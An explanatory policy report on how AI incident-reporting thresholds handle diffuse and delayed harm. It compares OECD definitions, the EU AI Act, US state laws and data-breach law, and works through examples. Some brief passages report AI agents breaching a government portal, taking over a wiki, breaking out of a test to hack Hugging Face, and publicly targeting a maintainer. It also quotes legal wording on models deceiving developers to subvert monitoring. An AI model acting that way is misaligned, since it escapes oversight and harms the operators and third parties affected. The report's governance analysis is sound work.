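# Severity thresholds for AI incidents with diffuse or delayed harm

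## What are diffuse and delayed harms, and how do severity thresholds work?

AI incident reporting is the set of rules and habits for deciding how serious a case is and whom to tell when an AI system causes harm. Nobody can investigate every complaint about a chatbot, so companies and governments sort cases with severity thresholds. A severity threshold is a level of harm, a number of people affected or a sum of money at which a case moves to a higher class or somebody must report it.

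Most of these thresholds fit sudden, grave events with identifiable victims. AI systems can also cause diffuse harm, which is small for each person but reaches many people, and delayed harm, which occurs or becomes visible long after the event that caused it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight reporting criteria, which they had drawn from existing law and other safety fields, on ten AI incidents. The criteria worked reliably for sudden events that were severe on their own. The assessors could escalate harm that built up from many small cases only because one criterion let them group related cases. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them, but simple arithmetic shows the same weakness.

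### The OECD's definitions

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual harm from potential harm.

An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count: harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm falls under health, and financial harm under property. An incident is serious if someone dies or if any of these harms is serious, though a disruption of infrastructure must also be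 irreversible. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

An AI hazard is a case that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, pharmacy software might have a fault that sometimes multiplies a dose by ten. The fault is a hazard from the day the pharmacy installs the software. If a pharmacist spots a wrong dose before handing over the pills, that is a near miss. If a patient takes the pills and is sick for a day, that is an incident, and if the patient dies, it is a serious incident.

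Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, so the pharmacist's catch would be an incident in their scheme but a hazard in the OECD's. Comparing incident totals from two sources therefore requires checking whether each one counts near misses.

The OECD definition of an incident sets no minimum level of harm. If an AI billing system overcharges one customer by four euros, that is financial harm and, read literally, an AI incident. Diffuse harm therefore easily qualifies as an incident, but deciding when it is "serious" is harder. Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of that word to each jurisdiction. They note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and that they worded the definition to allow for this. They don't specify how many incidents it takes, over what period, or who would add them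 up.

The OECD's later reporting form does not make it easier to add up small harms across many people. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, seven of them mandatory, including severity. The number of people affected, the economic loss and the date of first known occurrence are optional, although countries may require them. A company could file a complete report of the four-euro overcharge, classify it as an "incident", and omit that it affected 2 million customers.

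### The parts of a threshold

Suppose a law obliges an AI provider (the company that supplies an AI system) to notify a regulator within 72 hours of discovering that a single malfunction has cost any customer 1,000 euros or more in one calendar month. The law is invented, but any real threshold involves the same six decisions:

- The unit of count is what the rule treats as one: here, one malfunction. It could also be a person, a loss, a case report or a version of a model.
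- The measure of harm is the quantity that somebody has to work out. Here it is the money lost by a single customer. Other rules use the total loss, the number of people or the length of an outage.
- The cut-off is the value at which the duty begins, 1,000 euros.
- The time window is the period over which harm adds up, one calendar month.
- The reporting clock is the time allowed for the report, together with the event that starts it: 72 hours from discovery.
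- Somebody must do the counting. Here it is the provider, and not the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) or a public body.

The unit of count is probably the hardest of the six to settle. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure, or harm from one model spread across many deployments, counts as one incident or many. If 300 companies build the same faulty model into their products and each sees a three-hundredth of the damage, counting by company may produce 300 incidents, each too small to report. The choice also affects research data. The AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a severity scale for entries in a public database of AI incidents, rates each incident separately, so its figures miss harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

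Reporting deadlines vary widely. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a California law that gives developers of the most advanced AI 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 allow 72 hours. The event that starts the deadline matters as much as its length. In 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in software or the world) breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by email to a general public inbox, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A 72-hour deadline would rule out that delay if it ran from discovery, but not if it ran from the end of the company's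 investigation.

When harm is slow, even the dates of an incident are unclear. The European Commission's reporting template has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, it does not formally define them, so the "end" could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Those two days are close together for a batch of wrong invoices but may be decades apart for an illness.

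Sidhu and colleagues think that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection to reports from the people harmed. Those reports mostly go to the business the person dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The poll covered consumer products in general, but someone who has lost four euros to a billing system seems unlikely to make more effort to report it.

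### Diffuse harm, delayed harm and standing conditions

People often lump slow or spread-out harms together. There are at least three different cases, and each defeats a threshold in its own way.

A petrol station causes diffuse harm if its pumps deliver 1% less fuel than the display shows. Each driver loses less than a euro a visit and hardly anyone notices, but the station gains on every sale.

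Lung disease from asbestos is a delayed harm. A roofer may spend a summer cutting asbestos sheets, feel fine, and fall ill thirty years later, when the employer has closed and the co-workers have moved away.

A standing condition is an ongoing harm with no clear start, no end and no single triggering event. For example, people who live beside a busy road lose a little sleep every night because of the traffic, but nobody can identify the night the harm began or a single lorry that caused it.

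The roofer's disease is a concentrated harm, as grave as harm to one person can be. The short measure at the pump is diffuse but immediate, and its cause can be dated to the day somebody set the pump wrongly. The harm from the road is also diffuse, but it is a standing condition because its cause has no such date. A harm can also be both diffuse and delayed, as when a pollutant slightly raises a whole town's risk of illness twenty years later.

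Gomez and colleagues apply the term to AI, and their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. They treat this as harm that is already happening, not just a hazard. The figure alone does not establish that, because it includes people who would have shown the same signs without using a chatbot, but Gomez and colleagues also cite reported hospitalisations and deaths.

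### The arithmetic of a missed harm

Suppose the AI billing system overcharges 2 million customers by 4 euros each, for a total of 8 million euros. Under the invented law above, the provider does not have to report this, because the worst-affected customer lost only 4 euros and the cut-off is 1,000. If the system overcharged 200 million customers, the total would be 800 million euros, but the provider still would not have to report it because the largest single loss would still be 4 euros. Now suppose a different fault costs five people 2,000 euros each. The provider must report that fault, even though the total loss is 10,000 euros, 1/800 of the original overcharge.

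Other rules reverse the result. One is a headcount rule, which depends on the number of people affected, whatever the harm to each.

| Rule | 5 people lose €2,000 each | 2 million people lose €4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person loses €1,000 or more | Report | No report |
| Losses total €1 million or more | No report | Report |
| 10,000 people or more lose money | No report | Report |

A lawmaker who wants both cases reported can join two of these rules with an "or". Even then, a large loss can go unreported if the time window is too short. If the billing system took the 4 euros in twelve monthly instalments of about 33 cents, customers would lose about 667,000 euros a month. A provider applying the 1 million euro rule month by month would report nothing, even though its customers lost 8 million euros over the year. Closing that gap requires an aggregation rule, which obliges whoever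 counts to add related small events together and judge them as one.

A loss of 4 euros per person is small, but US consumer law can treat small losses as substantial when many people suffer them. In its 1980 statement on unfair business practices, the FTC (Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency) wrote that trivial harms did not concern it, but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". The injury must also outweigh the benefits of the practice, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The FTC did not expect emotional harm to count in ordinary cases, so the statement is a weak precedent for a chatbot that leaves millions of people slightly more anxious, though a good one for overcharging.

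Delayed harm can fall below a reporting threshold solely because of the time window, even when every case is serious. Suppose a fault in an AI system that gives medical advice eventually does serious harm to 200 people: 2 in the first month, 18 over the rest of the first year, and 180 over the next four years. If the provider must report when 10 people suffer serious harm in the first month after release, it does not have to report, because only 2 do. A rolling one-month window would not trigger a report either, because if cases arrive evenly within each period, there are never more than four a month. A one-year window would trigger a report about six months after release, when the tenth case arrives. But a longer window gives a later warning, and it works only if somebody connects each case with the software, which becomes less likely as the years pass.

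Neither calculation suits an ongoing condition, because there is no event to link the people or dates to. A trigger designed for events is therefore either always active or never active.

### What a classification is for

The right threshold also depends on what people will do with the answer.

Inside a company, the severity class determines which team gets the case and how fast. A false alarm takes only some staff time, so the threshold can be low. It can't be arbitrarily low, because somebody has to check the alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and workload to become harder to balance as systems grow. For the billing fault, a few dozen similar complaints in a week would be enough reason to investigate.

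A report to a regulator may lead to an inspection or a penalty, so the threshold has to be higher and much more precise. Wei and Heim describe what happened when the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. A threshold that is too low gives the regulator too many reports of little use. The total loss is a sensible measure here because the 8 million euros matters more to the regulator than any one customer's 4 euros.

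Victims need to be told about an incident when they can act on the information. A customer who is owed 4 euros mostly needs the refund, but a person whose exposure may cause illness in ten years needs to know now, before any harm has occurred, so that a doctor can watch for it. The threshold for notifying victims is therefore the risk to the individual, because if it were based on harm already done, they would be told too late.

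The threshold should be lowest when the purpose is learning, because most of the information comes from incidents that caused little or no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that recorded only major harm would have missed more than 99% of these reports.

Learning and accountability also conflict here, because people do not volunteer their near misses to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both purposes are rare in practice. US aviation separates the two by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting scheme. The scheme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. A US railway scheme modeled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers, who compete hard and have been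 reluctant to share technical details, may be just as difficult to recruit.

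## What do current AI incident rules and databases count?

In July 2025, by Wei and Heim's count, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those that run chatbots. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. The European and American rules differ in wording and deadlines, but none expressly requires a company to add up small harms from separate events, though the EU rules leave some room for it.

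### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products. The billing system that overcharges 2 million customers by 4 euros each is probably not high-risk, in which case its provider would not have to report the overcharging under the first duty, however large the total.

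Article 73 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
- somebody infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
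- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The provider must report immediately, and at the latest 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states). A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete first report.

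Article 73 helps with delayed harm because it sets no limit on how late the harm can appear. Suppose a high-risk AI controller in a domestic boiler slowly poisons a resident with carbon monoxide, and a doctor discovers the lasting damage six years later. That is still a serious incident, and the 15 days for reporting it begin when the provider learns of it. However, someone first has to connect the illness with the boiler.

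The Act leaves "serious" largely undefined, so most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which was open for comment from September to November 2025. The Commission's later proposal to amend the Act still listed this guidance as under preparation. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the interpretations below could change.

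#### Fundamental rights

Article 3(49) does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights. Read literally, it would make one unlawful rejection of one job applicant reportable. The Commission thinks providers should report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", because otherwise authorities would receive many reports that require no action. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with certain names or addresses, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from ethnic minorities.

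All three examples are patterns across many decisions. A rejected applicant usually can't tell why the system rejected them, and the provider may discover the discrimination only by comparing thousands of decisions. A provider that follows the draft therefore has to examine decisions in aggregate, at least when looking for discrimination. The interference must be significant as well as large-scale. The draft gives no figure for "large scale", so a provider whose credit model wrongly rejected 300 people in one city would have to guess whether that qualifies.

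#### Health and property

For harm to health, the draft describes what happens to one person: a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, a chronic disease, or a psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning. A footnote adds that anyone judging how serious a harm is should normally consider its "scale and scope" and its financial cost. This footnote is probably the draft's broadest basis for covering diffuse harm, because a regulator could cite it to treat many slight injuries as one serious harm. But it is a weak basis for a duty, because it is only a footnote in an unfinished text and the Commission offers no method for weighing the number of victims against the harm to each.

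The passage on property leaves much less room for adding up harm across owners. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Suppose the boiler controller wears out a part in 500,000 boilers that cost 2,000 euros each, and every owner pays 80 euros for a repair. The owners lose 40 million euros in total, but the provider would probably have nothing to report, because 80 euros is only 4% of the price and the boilers still work. The provider would probably have to report a single boiler that the controller ruined beyond repair. The 5% floor also makes little sense for purely financial losses, because an overcharge has no purchase price.

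#### Widespread infringements

The definition of a widespread infringement in Article 3(61) seems designed for diffuse harm, because no individual has to suffer grave harm. It covers an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. The breach must also meet one of two geographical tests. Either the actual or likely harm is to people in at least two member states other than the one where the breach originated or where the responsible company is based, or the same operator is committing the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once.

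In the draft, however, the Commission concludes that a provider must report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. On this reading, the concept of widespread infringement only shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 2. The reading is defensible, since the first paragraph of Article 73 creates a duty to report only serious incidents. But under it, a breach that slightly harms people in ten countries does not have to be reported unless it also leads to one of the four outcomes.

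Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple link between cause and effect. They mention the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, but each fuel company could reply that its own software had worked as intended. Their objection seems right for cases like this but too strong for discrimination, where the Commission's own examples involve many decisions by one system. They also criticise the lack of a structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report incidents, which matters because sometimes only people outside the company notice a slight harm.

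The duty is narrower still where another EU law already requires incident reports. For medical devices and for many banks and infrastructure operators, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

### What the 2026 postponement changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators explained in the recitals that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late.

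The Omnibus did not amend Article 73. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that application dates stay the same unless the new regulation specifically changes them. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to have little or nothing to apply to yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed.

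Another amendment changes who receives some of the reports. Under Article 73, providers report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Under the new Article 75(1a), some providers will report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. With some exceptions, this applies when the same company makes both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. This should make patterns easier to find. If 27 national authorities each received two reports about the same fault, any one of them might dismiss it, but the AI Office would have all 54. National authorities must also pass serious incidents on to the Commission, which could look for patterns in other systems too.

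The postponement is worse for delayed harm. Under Article 111(2), the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Moving the date for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore exempts another 16 months of products. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years. If someone discovered in 2033 that the tool had always discriminated, the provider would have no duty to report it under Article 73.

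### General-purpose models

The Omnibus did not delay the incident-reporting duty for general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents for AI systems, not models, so the details come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance.

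The law firm act legal summarises the reporting deadlines in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and 10 days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

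Providers may report several similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. A company could report 40 similar serious injuries together, but grouping 40 slight injuries does not make them count as a serious one.

The Code covers smaller events indirectly. A full report must include any patterns from the provider's monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as aggregate data on near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses can also require a company to reassess its whole safety framework as part of its internal risk management under the Code, although the AI Act never mentions them. A company that signs the Code therefore has to watch for small events, but it has to put them in an incident report only if something serious has also happened.

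Companies sometimes report more than they have to. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. Hennis, who writes for a compliance-training firm, doubts that the case met the definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages is hardly serious harm to property. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, so its decision is weak evidence of what another company would do with a doubtful case nobody had noticed.

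### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 obliges developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis by the California State Assembly and a commentary by Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
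- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Gomez and colleagues quote a version of the first category that also includes property damage. Their wording comes from section 1107, in the part of SB 53 that amends the Labor Code and protects whistleblowers. The definition that governs companies' reports is in the Business and Professions Code, and its first category does not mention property.

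The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarises the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than 1 billion dollars in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack autonomously. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

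SB 53's billion-dollar threshold applies to the total loss across all victims of a single incident. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own and stole 20 dollars from each of 60 million bank accounts, the total would be 1.2 billion dollars and the developer would have to report the attack. If the model took the same money in three separate attacks of 400 million dollars each, none would reach the threshold. The state could argue that the three attacks were a single incident, but SB 53 has no rule for deciding that.

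Injuries add up in the same limited way, and only serious ones count. A chatbot that left 10 million people slightly more anxious would fall far short of the threshold. A chatbot whose advice put 60 people in hospital would have seriously injured more than 50, but it would be hard to call that a single incident if each person was hurt in a separate conversation over two years. Giving the advice would probably not be one of the listed kinds of conduct either.

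Three of the four categories require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that the fourth, on deception, combines so many disputed conditions that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report even the July 2026 episode in which its agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A company often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, without an investigation. Arnold and Llerena want reports to produce that information, but under the current laws companies need it to know whether they must report.

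The contents of a report also limit what a regulator can add up. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting mechanism must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list omits the number of people affected and any link to earlier incidents. But members of the public can use the same mechanism, so a regulator might receive many complaints about one fault. The new office that runs the scheme has rulemaking powers and could perhaps ask for more information.

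| Rule | What triggers a report | Can small harms be added together? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) | In effect yes for discrimination; arguably for health, under a footnote in the draft guidance; apparently not for property damage under 5% of the price |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Similar outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | No express rule; similar incidents can share a report |
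| California, New York and Illinois | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; deception; more than 50 serious casualties or 1 billion dollars | Only within a single incident |

### The stress test by Gomez and colleagues

Gomez and colleagues asked which of their eight criteria would have triggered a response to each of their ten incidents, and on what evidence. They were judging whether an incident needs an international response, not whether a company must report it to its regulator. "Escalate" means that countries have to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

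An assessor takes the criteria in order:

1. AI causation: was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military AI?
3. Immediate escalation: did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it escalates even without confirmed harm.
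4. Pattern detection: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Harm: does it belong to a recognised category, and is it at Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Cross-border spread: does containing it require international coordination?
7. Irreversible cross-border harm: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
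8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness in other systems or countries?

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, create sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm from chatbots, across several providers | Escalate |
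| AI coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
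| Russian-linked websites plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The three discarded cases were serious. Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, the targeting systems because of the military exclusion, and the shooting because AI did not cause the danger, though it might have helped to detect it.

The Grok images and the psychological harm are the cases most relevant to diffuse harm. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour. An assessor might rate one image at Level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues put the whole pattern at Level 4 or 5. Without the fourth criterion, an assessor would have judged the images one by one and might have escalated none of them. Assessors also escalated the psychological harm only after grouping many interactions that were each too slight to qualify.

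The severity ratings for these two cases are a weak point. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category when measured against the scale's quantified descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. Both cases scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way of combining them. The most likely explanation is that the assessors judged the total harm to be worse than the scale could express, because it has no good descriptions for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. If so, grouping related cases is necessary but not enough, because assessors also need a way to rate the group.

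#### What they found in existing laws

Gomez and colleagues also checked the AI Act and SB 53 for the weaknesses they had found in their own criteria. They based these findings on the texts and did not apply the laws to the ten incidents.

Most reporting duties begin only after confirmed harm. A developer may see a model give someone help with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied its weights, without ever learning what happened next. The people who could assess the harm don't know about the event that started it. Gomez and colleagues would require reports before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must notify it of any case of smallpox. This would help with some delayed harms, but only those that begin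 with an alarming event.

Assessing incidents one by one is the most important weakness for diffuse harm. Gomez and colleagues find no rule for aggregating incidents in SB 53, and they note that the AI Act mentions effects spreading "at scale" but has no procedure for detecting patterns. Their criticism of the EU looks slightly too harsh, because the Commission's draft includes examples of discrimination that can only be identified by comparing multiple decisions.

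Some thresholds are also impossible to apply. To use the fundamental-rights test in Article 3(49), a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would infringe each one, and look for signs of infringement in its own data. The Commission's "large scale" condition would reduce the number of reports, but developers would still have to do that work. SB 53's thresholds are easy to apply but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both 50 casualties and a billion dollars. They also found that criteria designed for events work poorly for ongoing harm.

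Apart from the small sample, Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements. They propose checking the results through exercises with a wider range of participants. Two further limits seem at least as important. All ten cases were already public and notable, so the test can't show how many unnoticed incidents the criteria would miss. It also can't show how many false alarms the pattern rule would raise if a company applied it to thousands of routine complaints a week. False alarms are probably the main practical objection to such a rule.

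### What public databases miss

Public databases have no billion-dollar threshold, and the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones. In principle, it could record the diffuse harms that the laws leave out, but its entries correspond only loosely to the amount of harm. Gomez and colleagues list the database's identification numbers for nine of their ten cases. The Grok images, which thousands of people made independently, have one number, while the influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence have four, so counting entries would make the campaigns seem four times as harmful as the images. The database's editors are aware of the problem. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Kevin Paeth and colleagues, which called aggregate harm a persistent challenge for indexing incidents.

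A database can only include what somebody has noticed and made public. National intelligence analysis, investigative journalism and independent audits of the media uncovered the link between the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete access to AI companies' data would not have revealed it. In other cases only the company has the evidence, and it has little incentive to publish. Harms with an identifiable victim and a clear story are therefore likely to be overrepresented. A journalist can write about a chatbot user who ends up in hospital, but is unlikely to hear about a 4-euro overcharge that the customers themselves may not have noticed.

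Even a complete list of incidents would not include exposure, the number of people, uses or transactions that the harm could have affected. Without it, nobody can tell whether a rise in entries comes from more dangerous systems, more users or more press coverage. OpenAI could estimate the share of its users who show signs of a mental health crisis because it knows how many users it has. Gomez and colleagues think there are still too few recorded incidents to establish a normal rate, and that AI companies would probably have to pool their data.

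The companies' figures are not yet comparable, however. Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Their measure only partly overlaps with OpenAI's. OpenAI also reports a share of users rather than conversations, so the two figures can't be added together.

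## How does data-breach and cybersecurity law count people and repeated events?

Data-breach law has dealt with diffuse harm for more than twenty years. When thieves copy a company's customer list, most customers never notice any damage, a few suffer fraud, and nobody can predict which ones. Lawmakers did not want to wait for the fraud, so they chose triggers that a company can check soon after the leak, such as the number of people in the stolen file. Cybersecurity law covers outages as well as leaks, and some of it requires companies to add repeated small events together.

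### The 500-person rule in US health care

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical records held by US hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and by the contractors that handle records for them. *Breach Notification Rule*, a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes three notices. A hospital that discovers a breach must write to every affected patient within 60 days, even if there is only one. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the hospital must also inform the media there. The third notice goes to HHS, and its timing depends on how many people the breach affects.

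If a breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients. For smaller breaches, eCFR's *Notification to the Secretary* requires the hospital to keep a log and report the year's entries within 60 days of the end of the calendar year. If a clinic discovers on 5 January 2026 that a nurse has emailed 60 patients' test results to the wrong address, it must write to the patients by early March 2026 but has until 1 March 2027 to notify HHS.

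The regulator therefore still learns of small breaches, but after a delay. The AI incident rules in Europe and the US require no such yearly report of incidents below their thresholds.

In its report to Congress for 2022, HHS counted about 64,000 breaches that each affected fewer than 500 people, roughly 257,000 people in total, and 626 larger breaches that affected about 42 million. The smaller breaches were 99% of the events but involved less than 1% of the people, so the prompt reports HHS received on the other 1% of breaches covered nearly everyone affected.

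The rule works less well when one fault causes many small breaches, because HIPAA has no rule for adding them together. *HIPAA Breach Notification to HHS*, a guide from the compliance company Accountable, tells clinics to enter each incident separately in the yearly return. Suppose 300 clinics use the same faulty appointment software and each loses the records of 40 patients. Together they have lost 12,000 records, but each breach is small enough that the clinic can wait until the following year to report it. The software company must notify each clinic, so it may be the only party that knows the total early on, but HIPAA does not require it to report that total to HHS. The public may never learn the total, because the law only requires HHS to publish a list of breaches involving more than 500 people, according to the Federal Register's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health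 Information* (2009).

#### A trigger that comes before harm

Under the HHS guide, any use or disclosure of records that the privacy rules forbid is presumed to be a breach, even without evidence that a patient was harmed, unless the hospital demonstrates a low probability that the data has been compromised. The hospital must consider at least four factors: what the data reveals and how easily it identifies people, who received it, whether that person viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. Properly encrypted records are exempt.

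The 2009 version of the HHS rule covered only breaches that posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. HHS replaced this harm test in 2013, partly out of concern that some organisations had read it as setting a much higher threshold than HHS intended. The change matters for AI incidents because a company that must judge future harm before it reports has an interest in judging it to be small.

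### State cut-offs

US states have their own breach laws for other personal data, such as Social Security numbers and bank details. These laws generally require a company to notify the people affected, but they differ on when it must also tell the state. Companies must inform the attorney general when a breach affects at least 250 residents in Texas, or more than 500 in California. New York requires this even if a breach affects only one resident.

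These figures look like administrative choices rather than measurements of harm, and each counts only one state's residents. If a retailer lost the records of 10,000 people spread evenly across the 50 states, 200 would live in each state, too few to require a report to the attorney general of Texas or California. A company that lost the records of 600 Californians would have to report to California's attorney general, although the harm is much smaller.

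### The GDPR's test of risk

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no minimum number of affected people for reporting a breach. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is likely to be high.

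A clinic that sends one person's HIV test result to that person's employer would have to notify both the authority and the patient. A bank that loses an encrypted laptop with a million customer records might not have to notify either, provided the key is safe and the bank has a copy of the data. The EU authorities' guidelines list the number of people affected as one of several factors that determine the risk, and a breach can be severe even if it affects only one person.

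The guidelines also let an organisation report several breaches in one notification if they involve the same kind of data, breached in the same way, within a fairly short time. As with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, this reduces paperwork but does not make several trivial events reportable when combined.

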